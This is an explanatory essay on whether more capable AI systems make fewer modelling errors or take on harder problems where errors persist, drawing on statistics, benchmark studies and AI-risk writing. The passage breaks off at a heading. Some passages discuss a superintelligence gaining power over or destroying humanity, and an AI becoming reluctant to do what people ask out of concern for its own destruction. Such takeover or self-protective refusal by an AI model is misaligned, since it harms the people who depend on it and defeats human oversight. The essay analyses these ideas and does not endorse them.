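# Do more capable systems make fewer modelling errors, or meet harder problems where errors persist?

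## What a modelling error is, and why difficulty must be separated from capability

An agent that acts on purpose, whether a person, a company or a computer program, relies on a model of the world, which is a set of expectations about how things are and what each possible action would lead to. A doctor, for example, has a model of how quickly a patient's kidneys will clear a drug. Every such model leaves out most of the world and contains some errors. Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about what happens to these errors as agents become more capable. Their disagreement matters for judging whether a very advanced AI system might do serious harm by accident.

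One view is that greater intelligence removes modelling errors. Its limiting case, described in Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, is an agent that makes no real error a human could systematically predict in advance. A second view, defended in the online essay *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, is that greater intelligence takes agents into harder and messier domains, where their models are inaccurate again. A third view is that no level of intelligence can remove all error. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) applies this even to a mind with arbitrarily large computing power, as long as it is subject to the laws of physics.

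The two answers partly conflict, but some of the apparent conflict arises because people count different things as errors, or count errors on different sets of tasks.

### Modelling errors, slips and wrong goals

A modelling error is a gap between what an agent's model of the world predicts and what happens. Plans also fail for other reasons, such as slips, where someone fails to carry out a sound plan. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) draws on roughly 1,000 incidents to explain how people come to do things they did not intend. In one example, a driver means to stop at the fish store on the way home from work. The route to the store is almost the same as the route home, so the driver turns toward home out of habit and arrives without fish. The driver's model of the roads and the store was correct, so this was a slip rather than a modelling error.

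Now let the driver remember the turning, reach the store at half past six and find that it closed at six. The driver did exactly what they intended, and the plan failed because it rested on a false belief about opening hours. That is a modelling error. Or suppose that the store is open and the driver brings home a fine piece of fish, knowing perfectly well that the rest of the household had asked for a vegetarian dinner. Every prediction came true. What was wrong, at least by the household's lights, was the goal. (A driver who had honestly misheard the request would be back to a modelling error, this time about what other people want.)

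Medicine shows why the distinction matters. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason describes a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5, which is a slip. He also describes a junior doctor who fails to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease because the doctor does not know that such patients need an adjustment, which he calls a knowledge-based mistake. Both patients get the wrong dose, but having someone proofread the prescription would do little for the doctor who lacks the knowledge. Reason adds that knowledge-based mistakes are certain when people meet a novel situation and are unsure what they are doing. The same may apply to capable agents if they keep meeting new domains.

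The boundary is not always clear. Norman describes a user of an experimental text editor who tried to insert the word "edit" while the program was in command mode, and so destroyed the manuscript and then the means of recovering it. Norman classes this as a slip, but it also fairly clearly involves a false belief about the state of the machine. Any count of modelling errors depends on a rule for sorting such cases. A test score alone does not supply one, because a wrong answer may come from a bad model of the situation, a mistake in carrying out a step, or a system pursuing a different goal.

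### Bias, variance and noise

Statisticians have a standard way of taking prediction error apart. It applies to squared error, the square of the distance between the predicted value and the actual one, averaged over many cases. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) credits the result to Geman and colleagues:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose many copies of one learner, each trained on a different sample of experience, answer the same question. Bias is the distance between their average answer and the best possible answer, so this error repeats in the same direction. Variance measures how far the copies' answers scatter around their average, so this error differs from one attempt to the next. Noise is the scatter of actual outcomes around the best possible answer, and it would remain even if every copy gave that answer.

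For example, a drive might take 30 minutes on average, given the hour and the weather, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. Newcomers to the town who have each made a few trips guess 34 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. Bias contributes 4² = 16, variance 3² = 9 and noise 5² = 25, for an expected squared error of 50. A newcomer who learned the road perfectly would halve this error to 25, but could not remove the remaining noise.

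The remedies differ too. More data mainly reduces variance, while a stronger preference for simple models (regularisation) can reduce variance but increase bias. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) cautions that the simple sum holds only for squared error. This matters for AI because many tests of AI systems score answers as right or wrong. We can still ask whether a system fails these tests the same way every time or erratically, but the components of its error need not add up as they do for the drive.

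Some bias remains however much data a learner has. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) distinguishes the best possible predictor, the best predictor among the hypotheses a learner can express, and the predictor the learner actually arrives at. More data brings the learner closer to the best predictor it can express. If it can express only straight lines and the true relationship is a curve, even the best line will not match the curve. This is misspecification, which means that the truth is not among the hypotheses a model can express.

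Hüllermeier and Waegeman think one can safely neglect this problem for a large neural network because it can express so many hypotheses, though it then needs a great deal of data to choose well among them. Their argument assumes that the process generating the data does not change. If somebody swaps the coin halfway through a series of tosses, the first half is a good guide only to the old coin. An agent that moves from a familiar domain to an unfamiliar one is in a similar position, and it may not notice the change.

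### Noise is relative to what an agent can measure

Irreducible error is the error that remains for the best possible predictor with the information available. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) includes a theorem that no predictor, human or machine, has an expected squared error below this limit for given inputs. The limit depends on the inputs. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) uses the example of a fair die, whose roll is pure noise to someone who knows only that the die is fair but would be deterministic to someone who could measure all the relevant physical quantities.

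*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) describes interviews with families whose survey data, which ended when the children were 9, researchers had used to try to predict the children's school grades at age 15. For a boy called Charles in the paper, the best algorithm predicted an average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but he reported 1.75. That term he had been attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. No analysis of the survey could have revealed this, because it happened after the last measurement. His mother, who was in the house, discovered it, and his grades recovered.

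Lundberg and colleagues distinguish learning error from irreducible error. A better learning method or a larger training sample reduces only learning error. Reducing irreducible error requires changing the task, by measuring different features or asking about a different outcome. They list three sources of irreducible error: events that come too late, features that nobody recorded, and features that the survey recorded only in coarse categories. Better measurement would help with the last two. The wording of the question also matters. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, point out that whether somebody will have a child and when they will have one involve different amounts of noise, and that a person's vote at the next election is easier to predict than their vote three elections later.

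Extra measurements can turn some noise into ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two groups of cases that overlap when one feature is known and separate cleanly when a second is added, but the model with two features is harder to fit and needs more data. Extra features reduce noise on average, but they can make an individual case harder to predict. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the example of a property whose recorded features put the chance of a sale near zero. Learning that it is a Park Avenue penthouse may move that chance towards one half.

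This complicates the claim that some error is impossible for any intelligence to remove. A capable agent can build sensors, run experiments and ask questions, and so reduce error that a less resourceful agent could not. The claim must therefore be about information that no agent could obtain in time, which is a stronger claim than that today's best predictor has stopped improving. Yan and Rahal argue that nobody can know when all the reducible error has gone, which is a reason to doubt both confident statements of the limit and confident denials that one exists.

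An agent that cannot remove noise can still estimate how much there is. An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain, it rains about one time in five. Calibration alone takes little skill, since a forecaster who gives the yearly average every morning is also calibrated. But it distinguishes between two agents with the same error rate when only one expresses less confidence in its less reliable predictions.

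### Two error rates

Capability is how difficult a task a system can do at a given success rate. Difficulty is how much capability a task demands, and researchers must measure it independently of the system they are testing. If they call a task difficult because the system failed at it, they can attribute every failure to difficulty, and no evidence could count against the claim that capable systems err only because they take on harder problems.

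There are at least two ways to separate difficulty from capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated both together from 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They assumed that a score depends on the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, with a score of 50% where the two are equal. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would fit the scores equally well, so they anchored the scale by setting one benchmark's difficulty to zero. The method works because many models took the same tests; a single system's success rate on a single set of tasks could reflect a strong system on hard tasks or a weak one on easy tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) instead rates the demands of each task against written rubrics, so the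 difficulty levels do not depend on which systems were tested. Either way, a single number for capability is a simplification. Ho and colleagues found, for instance, that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

With difficulty measured separately, one can tell two error rates apart. The fixed-task error rate is the share of failures on a set of tasks that stays the same as systems improve. The attempted-task error rate is the share of failures on the tasks a system actually takes on, which may become harder as it improves. A simple version of the same model shows how far they can diverge. Let a system with ability a succeed on a task of difficulty d with probability

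1 / (1 + exp(−(a − d)))

and let its ability rise from 0 to 2.

| Ability a | Difficulty d | Share of tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0 | 12% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 73% |
| 0 | 3 | 95% |

On the original tasks, the failure rate falls from 50% to 12%. If users respond by giving the system tasks of difficulty 2, it fails 50% of the time, as the old system did on the original tasks. If they give it tasks of difficulty 3, it fails 73% of the time. The old system would have failed 95% of those tasks, but someone who saw only the failure rate in daily use would conclude that the system had become worse.

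Capability removes errors when difficulty is fixed, and harder problems bring them back when difficulty rises with capability, so both views can be true of one system over the same period. A mixed workload can hide a large improvement. A system that spends half its time on the old tasks and half on tasks of difficulty 3 fails about 42% of the time, which looks like slow progress because half the work is now harder.

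The formula leaves out irreducible error, because it sends failures towards zero as ability grows. Representing the third view would require adding a floor to the failure rate. If one task in ten fails however good the system is, the 12% in the table becomes 21%, and no gain in ability takes the rate below 10%. Both rates also count all failures equally, regardless of the damage they do. Reason observes that this damage depends largely on circumstances: switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassing, while working the wrong control in a nuclear power plant can be a catastrophe. If tasks were becoming more dangerous, errors could do more harm even if the attempted-task error rate stayed constant.

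### Where the views really disagree

The arithmetic doesn't determine how fast the difficulty of attempted tasks rises. If d rises by 1 while a rises by 2, the error rate on attempted tasks falls to 27%, and the optimists are right about daily work as well as old exams. Ho and colleagues found that AI capabilities and benchmark difficulties have both risen over time. This is weak evidence about the tasks people give AI in daily work, because benchmark designers look for tasks that current systems fail, and users may not. Reason does see human professionals moving towards the limits of their ability, and holds that "the best people can make the worst errors", partly because they try out new techniques.

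Headroom is the distance between current performance and the best performance possible on a task. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that there could be ample headroom above humans without omniscience being possible, so evidence that a limit exists does not show that it is close. Headroom is also hard to measure, because a small gain in score may not mean that performance is near its ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a finding that prediction markets beat simple statistical models of sports results by only 3%, but this figure refers to a measure of average error on which all gains look small. By that measure, adding the teams' win-loss records to a model based only on which team was at home gained 0.8 percentage points. The market gained another 0.4, half as much as the records added, which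 is not obviously negligible.

The remaining errors matter less if a system can detect where its model is unreliable. It can then decline the task, ask for help or collect the missing information, so users can let it attempt hard problems at lower risk. If its confidence stays high where its accuracy drops, nobody will be watching for the errors it makes on harder tasks.

Finally, capability may create errors of its own, though the table treats difficulty as a property of the task and capability as something that only helps. A system that searches through more plans has more chances to find one that looks excellent only because its model is wrong about it. An agent surrounded by other capable agents has to predict opponents who are also improving. If capability does create errors in these ways, even the comparison at fixed difficulty is less secure, because the task changes when a stronger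 system takes it on.

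## The view that greater capability removes modelling errors

People who expect capability to remove modelling errors claim, at their most careful, that we could not predict which way a very capable agent would be wrong. They do not usually claim that it would be right about everything. Arbital, an online reference work whose AI pages came largely from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, calls an agent epistemically efficient relative to an observer in a given domain if the observer cannot predict the direction of its errors there. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but we should never expect it to overestimate the number by 10%, because it could follow whatever reasoning led us to that expectation and lower its estimate accordingly.

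If an agent's estimates run too high by b on average, and an observer can see this, subtracting b from every estimate lowers the agent's expected squared error by b². An efficient agent has already made every correction of this kind that the observer could suggest. Its remaining errors may still be large. For example, its estimate for the star could be off by a factor of ten, as long as no weaker observer could have said whether it was too high or too low.

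Arbital's main analogy is the market for heavily traded shares. Prices are sometimes badly wrong and then correct sharply, but hardly anyone can reliably predict which way a large company's shares will move over the next month. Anyone who spots a predictable error can profit by trading on it, and the trade removes the error. Companies have no such mechanism for correcting their decisions. A company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive, because investors had known about a mistake for years but had no way to profit from correcting it. Knowledge held somewhere in a system therefore helps only if something applies it to the estimate or decision. It is plausible, but still an assumption, that a single very capable mind would do this reliably.

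Efficiency also has two conditions. First, the observer must have no private information. Charles's mother, who knew what the survey had missed, might well have predicted that the algorithm's forecast of his grades was too high. Second, as Arbital makes explicit, the agent must be able to learn a model at least as accurate as any that humans use. If humans could express the true hypothesis and the agent could not, humans would sometimes predict better. The definition therefore assumes that the agent has no misspecification that humans lack, but it does not show that training would produce such an agent.

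A reader's comment on the Arbital page tries to close this gap with a short proof. Suppose that a superintelligence corrects any bias it knows about, and that it is better than humans at predicting its own remaining errors. Then it could predict any error that humans could, and would already have corrected it. The proof is valid, but its second premise assumes most of what a sceptic would dispute. We can observe efficiency only within a domain and relative to a particular observer. Arbital suggests that an ordinary player should treat a modern chess program as making no mistakes that the player could recognise. The page does not extend this to the best human players with hours to think, and it says that no agents that choose strategies this well are known outside very limited domains.

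### Alexander's bet

As evidence that AI systems are moving towards efficiency, defenders of this view often cite mistakes that critics named in public and that later systems stopped making. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made this argument in *My Bet* in 2022. The image generator DALL-E had muddled his requests for stained glass windows, and he guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of the problems. A reader called Vitor disagreed, and the two agreed to bet on it. Vitor thought the failures showed that such systems lack an internal world model, and that truly solving them was "AI-complete", or about as hard as building a machine with general human intelligence.

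Alexander's evidence came from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who in January 2020 had published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, failed. Given a prompt in which someone put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. Alexander tried nine of the failed prompts on an advanced version of its successor, GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly they are marked. He also tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and scored the newer version at 4.5 out of six. In a story about a glass of cranberry juice with a spoonful of grape juice in it, the original had the drinker die, while the newer version had the drinker take a sip to find out whether the grape juice had ruined the taste. Alexander also tried similar examples of his own, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's by hand.

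This test is small and lenient. Marcus had chosen the prompts because a model failed on them, and these models' answers vary between attempts, so the old model might have got a few right on a second try. Alexander reported no second try, and he marked the answers himself. Still, some of the old answers were so far off (for the total on four plates with one cookie each, the model gave "24, 5 as a topping") that luck is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

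The bet covered five image prompts, including one for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, and ran to June 2025. Alexander declared victory after three months, based on results from Google's Imagen, but withdrew the claim when readers objected. In July 2025 he reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o had met the terms.

A class of errors that one informed critic had attributed to the lack of a world model disappeared within three years, mostly through larger and better-trained systems of broadly the same kind, so the error rate on those fixed tasks fell. Alexander did not claim more than that. He argued that someone could have repaired the faults of ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, one after another without ever making it intelligent, so the repairs to GPT-2's faults do not prove that nothing deeper is missing. He also described a cycle in which critics respond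 to each new model with slightly less trivial tasks that it still fails. Someone who believes that errors persist on harder problems would expect the same cycle.

### Whether larger models converge on one picture of the world

Vitor's objection was about what goes on inside these systems, and a list of repaired mistakes doesn't directly address that. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made a more direct argument in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They proposed that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the hypothesis is that large models increasingly recover the world that casts them.

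A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and gives similar lists to inputs it treats as similar. Huh and colleagues compared pairs of networks by finding each item's nearest neighbours in a collection according to each network, then measuring how much the two sets overlapped. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks in a standard test resembled each other more closely, while weak models varied. The researchers then compared models trained only on images with models trained only on text, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's neighbours among the pictures.

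They suggested three causes:

- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the choice.
- A larger model can express more functions, so it is more likely to be able to express the best one.
- Neural networks tend to find simple fits to their data, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with size.

They also worked out an idealised case in which models of different kinds of data must agree. Suppose the world is a series of distinct events, and that each event produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, so that neither loses any information. A common type of learner, which practises telling observations that occur close together in time from random pairs, ends up measuring the similarity of two observations a and b (up to a constant) as

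log [ P(a given b) / P(a) ]

where P(a given b) is the probability of finding a near b. The quantity is positive when the two occur together more often than chance would produce. It depends only on the underlying events, so it is the same for pictures and sentences. Real captions do lose information, and an eclipse and a belief in free speech are each hard to convey in the other medium. But Huh and colleagues recovered roughly the same arrangement of colours from how often colours occur together in photographs as from language models.

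If the hypothesis is right, modelling errors should decrease with scale. Huh and colleagues drew this conclusion about the false statements that language models invent, provided that future training data are diverse and lose little information about the world.

The convergence is real but far from complete. The highest overlap between language and vision models was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance with ten neighbours among 1,024 items. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is a lot. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the evidence came from the method of measurement. Certain similarity scores rise when models use longer lists of numbers to represent items, even if the models have nothing in common. Deeper models also tend to score higher because they have more layers to compare and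 researchers usually report the best-matching pair. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions to measure how much similarity arises by chance, then counting only the excess. After the correction, the correlation between language ability and one widely used measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for overlap between nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. As models improve, they thus become more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how far apart they place items.

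In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that the overlap between the neighbours image and text models give an item collapses in larger collections unless one counts proportionally more neighbours. Among recent models, it also stops rising with language ability. They concluded that image and text models share only coarse structure. Both might place a photograph near other photographs of dogs, for example, but differ on which of those is closest. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the overlap does keep rising with language ability in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) gives noise in the captions as a reason for such conflicting results. With one caption per scene, a sentence encoder of 22 million parameters scored higher than every seven-billion-parameter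 language model in the comparison. Once the researchers corrected for caption noise, it fell behind one family of language models on a video dataset.

Even perfect convergence would not establish accuracy. As models converge, the variance between them falls, but their average could still be far from the truth (high bias). Models that all learn from the same internet may well share its mistakes. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more faithfully, not to remove them. They also note that AI developers' shared habits and hardware push models towards each other. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the agreement may come from spurious correlations. Showing that capable systems have accurate models requires comparing those models with the world, not just with each other.

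### A proof that competent agents contain accurate models

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals in an environment, its choices contain an accurate model of that environment, however the agent was designed and trained.

The environment in the proof has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and a world model has to get these probabilities right. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals to achieve in order, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

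Richens and colleagues measure competence by a failure rate, δ, which is a form of regret: it compares the agent with the best possible agent and not with certain success. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 40% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must achieve it at least 36% of the time. Bad luck that no agent could avoid does not count against it. If the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth n, one can work out an estimate of each probability P from its choices, with an error of at most

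√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens 30% of the time, the largest possible errors are as follows.

| Depth n | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Small errors in an agent's model of its environment compound over many steps, so reaching long goals requires an accurate model. An agent that has only a tenth of the best possible success rate on very long goals must know its environment about as well as one that achieves nearly the best possible rate on goals a tenth as long.

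The method for extracting the model works like offering someone a series of bets. Suppose a robot can press a button that sometimes opens a door, and we want to know what probability its behaviour implies. We ask it to press the button 20 times, returning to it after each attempt, and give it two ways to succeed. If it first moves left, it succeeds if the door opens at most r times. If it first moves right, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times. We then repeat the request with r rising from 0. A perfect agent moves right while "more than r" is the likelier outcome and switches to the left once r reaches the median number of openings. If the door opens 70% of the time, it switches at r = 14, and 14/20 gives the right probability. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, because near the median the worse choice is almost as likely to succeed as the better one, and the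 error bound allows for this.

An agent that optimises only its next step is an exception. It has to pick the best action but not work out how good each action is, and Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover the probabilities from its choices. They tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents violated the proof's assumptions because all of them failed completely at some goals. But the average error of the recovered model was low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

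Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the proof to agents that choose partly at random. This version requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between left and right achieves at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing about the door. Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough for agents that do not randomise. If such an agent behaves perfectly and prefers to bet on the door opening twice in a row rather than staying shut once, then P² is at least 1 − P, so P is at least about 62%.

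The result also extends to agents that cannot see which state they are in, even if every state looks the same to them. The goals in the proof have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the button and press it as often as necessary. It only has to know which outcome is more likely, and it may achieve its goal without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes points out that this extension might fail if delay were penalised, and that it does fail in some environments if the goals concern what the agent observes. It is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that agents with poor information must understand the world around them.

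These theorems provide only part of an argument that greater capability removes modelling errors. They show that an agent competent at long and varied tasks in an environment cannot be badly wrong about how that environment generally behaves. But they assume this competence, and give no reason to think that an agent that has mastered one environment will be competent in the next, or in the same one after its probabilities have changed. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind are limited to domains where learning the dynamics is feasible. This is compatible with the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world will always be too large and complex for an agent to model accurately.

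The guarantee is also weak for rare events. If a transition, such as an accident, happens one time in a thousand, an agent that meets the standard of competence with a δ of 0.1 at a depth of 101 may still behave as though it happened more than five times as often, or never.

### Simulating the world instead of fitting it

The theorems give no reason to expect accuracy where an agent has no experience. Some people who expect mistakes almost to disappear at extreme levels of intelligence find a reason in simulation. An ordinary statistical model has many adjustable numbers, or parameters, and setting them all takes a lot of data. A simulation can have millions of moving parts that all follow the same rule with the same few parameters. Every molecule in a simulated glass of water, for instance, behaves according to the same constants. A little data can be enough to set those constants, and the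 simulation can then produce situations that nobody has observed.

According to this argument, a very intelligent agent would fit a simulation of atoms to its observations, then fit a faster, approximate model to the simulation's output. It would use the faster model to simulate molecules, and repeat the process for cells, people and eventually whole societies. The argument's supporters allow one exception, which is that the agent could not simulate an agent more intelligent than itself, because running the simulation would amount to building that agent.

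The first half of this is sound, and physics offers many examples. A model with fewer parameters has less variance for a given amount of data, and a correct rule also holds outside the range of that data. But somebody has to know the rule first. If the rule is wrong, the simulation is misspecified, and having few parameters makes this worse because the data has less room to correct the mistake. The parts must also be alike. Atoms of one kind are alike, but cells are only roughly alike, and people differ in ways that affect the outcome. Each quick model introduces some error, which carries into the next stage.

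In most domains, today's AI systems would have to learn the rule from data, which does not obviously help. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, observes that simulators learned from data are only ever approximately correct, and can be badly wrong about situations unlike those in the data. Knowing the laws may not be enough either. The physics of heating a building is well understood, but Jeen notes that an expert can take months to build an accurate simulator of a building, and cannot do it at all without knowing that building's layout and thermal properties. A simulation of the world would need this sort of detail about everything in it.

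Jeen's experiments suggest that an agent can sometimes manage without an accurate model. He tested a heating and cooling controller in three simulated buildings, starting with no simulator and no past data. After three hours of exploration, its model predicted the building's behaviour hardly better than an untrained network would. The model was then updated daily for a year. In two of the buildings, the controller's emissions over that year came within 3% of those of a controller that had practised for ten years on an exact copy of the building. In the third, they were 29% higher. A crude model may be enough if the agent can keep correcting it and early mistakes do little harm.

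### Why relative error may be what counts

In the summer of 1993 the mathematician Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that contained a serious gap, which took about a year to repair. This fits the second view, since the error occurred at the limit of what a brilliant person could do. But such errors would not help chimpanzees in any contest with humans, because winning does not require advanced mathematics and humans make far fewer errors than chimpanzees about the things it does require.

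Those who hold the first view apply the same reasoning to humans and a superintelligence. Some problems may always be too hard for it, but a plan to gain power over humans need not depend on solving them. The plan might require only problems that a person could solve with a thousand years to think and a hundred attempts, and a superintelligence might solve these in hours. Epistemic efficiency similarly allows for errors, but not ones that less capable people can predictably exploit. One reader of the Arbital page described a trading game in which all the other players were better. The market price might well be wrong, and any single bet against it might pay off, but betting at all would lose the reader money on average.

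This argument is hard to fault when applied to a contest. It requires only that the more capable side make fewer errors on the tasks that decide the outcome, and it does not depend on convergence, simulation or the absence of misspecification. But many of the harms people fear from advanced AI are accidents, where the damage depends on how wrong the agent is in absolute terms, and so on how far its capability has led it into problems it cannot model well. If an agent misjudges how a new pathogen spreads or how a power grid responds to a fault, the damage is no smaller because humans would have misjudged it more.

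## The view that capable agents move into domains they cannot model accurately

An agent could keep meeting problems that it models badly for two reasons. One is that once it handles its present work well, it or its users turn to something harder, although the agent could, at least in principle, stop taking on harder tasks. The other is that the world is far larger than any agent in it, so a model small enough to fit inside the agent has to leave most of the world out, whichever tasks the agent takes on.

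### How attempts run ahead of skill

*Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, an essay published in January 2025 under the name juggins, argues that an agent that keeps taking on harder tasks will keep failing at some of them, however intelligent it is. Its premises are that agents become skilled by acting, not just by absorbing facts, and that acting in new ways involves failure. It adds that there is always a harder task, and that skill generalises only so far, so doing old tasks well does not guarantee doing a new one well. The essay's term for the distance between what a system attempts and what it does reliably is the "incompetence gap".

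The first premise relies on the difference between knowing that something is true and knowing how to do something. juggins thinks that even theoretical knowledge comes mostly from practice, as people or whole societies try things and write down what happened. An AI trying to do something radically new would therefore have no written record to help it. One reader objected that books and schools exist because recorded knowledge saves people from repeating each other's failures, and suspected that existing data is already enough to work out how to do many things that nobody has tried. juggins accepted that knowledge reduces the number of failures an agent needs. They disagree about how many are still needed, which surely varies between fields. A mathematician can check a new proof without running an experiment, but how patients respond to a new drug may depend on facts about the human body that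 nobody has recorded.

Information theory gives some support to the second premise. If the only feedback is success or failure, an attempt conveys at most one bit of information on average, when the two outcomes are equally likely. The average falls to 0.29 bits when the chance of success is 95%, and to 0.08 when it is 99%, so an agent learns little from tasks it already does reliably. But most feedback is richer than this, and an agent can often practise first in a simulation or on a small scale, where failures need not hurt anyone. The premise is therefore a good reason to expect failures during learning, but a weaker reason to expect them in use.

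A harder task always seems to exist, such as forecasting the weather a day further ahead, but nobody has to attempt it. On generalisation, the argument requires only that skill transfers incompletely, which is easy to accept. How much of it transfers matters a great deal, because this affects how wide the gap is.

The earlier simple formula for success rates shows how such a gap could persist. Under this formula, a system fails 1% of tasks whose difficulty is 4.6 units below its ability, and half of those whose difficulty equals its ability. Suppose a 99% success rate counts as reliable. If users give the system tasks spread evenly between these two difficulty levels, it will fail about 15% of them. The figure is the same for weak and strong systems, because the formula depends only on the distance between ability and difficulty. As before, the failure rate falls if difficulty rises more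 slowly than ability.

juggins expects people to use AI systems inside the gap because the systems will be useful there. Developers will release their products, the public will adopt them, and a system can be extremely impressive and still get a lot wrong. juggins offers this as a correction to a familiar story in which an AI goes from clearly below human level to something like omnipotence while doing nothing except quietly gaining abilities. The reader quoted above predicted that millions of people would soon give AI systems access to their email and bank accounts, and that each year without a catastrophe would make people less careful. juggins agreed with both predictions. The reader also described how developers would find and fix the failures they could anticipate, until only those they could not anticipate remained. If that is right, a falling number of known errors is poor evidence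 about the rest.

An agent could close the gap by declining tasks it cannot do reliably. juggins takes seriously the possibility that an AI that knew some of its actions could destroy it might become reluctant to do what people ask. Declining tasks this way would require the system to recognise which ones it cannot do reliably, and it is uncertain how well systems can do this. It would also require people to accept the refusal, and a company whose system turns down difficult work may lose customers to a competitor whose system attempts it.

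### Improvements spent on doing more

Safety engineers have described the same pattern in organisations unrelated to advanced AI. According to the law of stretched systems, associated with the researchers David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, people soon use any improvement in a system to work faster and more intensely, so the system keeps operating at the limit of its capacity. Woods (2002) notes in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* that many others had observed this before him.

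Woods's main example comes from a history of the 1991 Gulf War by Anthony Cordesman and Abraham Wagner. Much of the equipment was meant to reduce fatigue and simplify the operators' tasks. Commanders instead used nearly every advance to ask people to "do more, do it faster and do it in more complex ways", and operators often needed exceptional expertise and endurance to use the equipment. Woods replaces the military terms with general ones and remarks that the passage could have come from a study of health care or air traffic management. He also cites NASA's inquiry into the loss of its Mars Climate Orbiter spacecraft.

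This supports the essay's conclusion without relying on its premises about learning. The AI need not be ambitious, or even have goals, because the pressure comes from people who want more output. Woods adds that operators adapt to the new complexity by working around it, which hides it from designers. When a failure still happens, reviewers tend to blame human error. If the same happens with AI, some accidents that begin with a system's bad model of the situation will be recorded as user mistakes.

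The law is a generalisation from case studies, though, and its wording allows no exceptions, which is some reason for doubt. It also describes activity rather than error. The passage on the Gulf War describes strain on the operators but gives no figures for their error rate. Even in Woods's account, failures get past the operators' adaptations only occasionally. The law is therefore a reason to expect more capable systems to attempt harder tasks, but it does not imply that difficulty rises fast enough to cancel the gain from greater capability.

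### Why mistakes could add to the danger

juggins meant the essay as a warning, but some readers found it reassuring because an AI that makes mistakes is less likely to defeat humanity. A superintelligence could still be competent enough to overpower people, and it might also kill them by accident, for example by mishandling very advanced physics. Its mistakes might make a deliberate attack fail, but juggins expects this to protect people only slightly in the long run, because destroying humanity would not remain at the limit of its abilities for long.

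A single attempt at a task beyond its limit can be enough for a superintelligence to cause an accident, however many easier tasks it has done perfectly. This is true even if, as suggested earlier, the tasks that decide a contest with humans are well within its reach.

Whether accidents would become worse overall depends on how fast reliability grows relative to power. If a new system fails a tenth as often as the old one, but each failure does a hundred times the damage, the expected damage from the same number of attempts is ten times as large. People usually demand more reliability when more is at stake, and may do so with AI. But they can measure reliability by testing only if early failures are survivable and later tasks resemble the earlier ones.

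juggins also doubts that humans would recognise a superintelligence's errors. That is close to Arbital's idea of epistemic efficiency, so on this point the first two views hardly conflict. Someone could accept that no human will ever catch a superintelligence in a predictable error and still expect it to cause a disaster through an unpredictable one.

### A world larger than the agent

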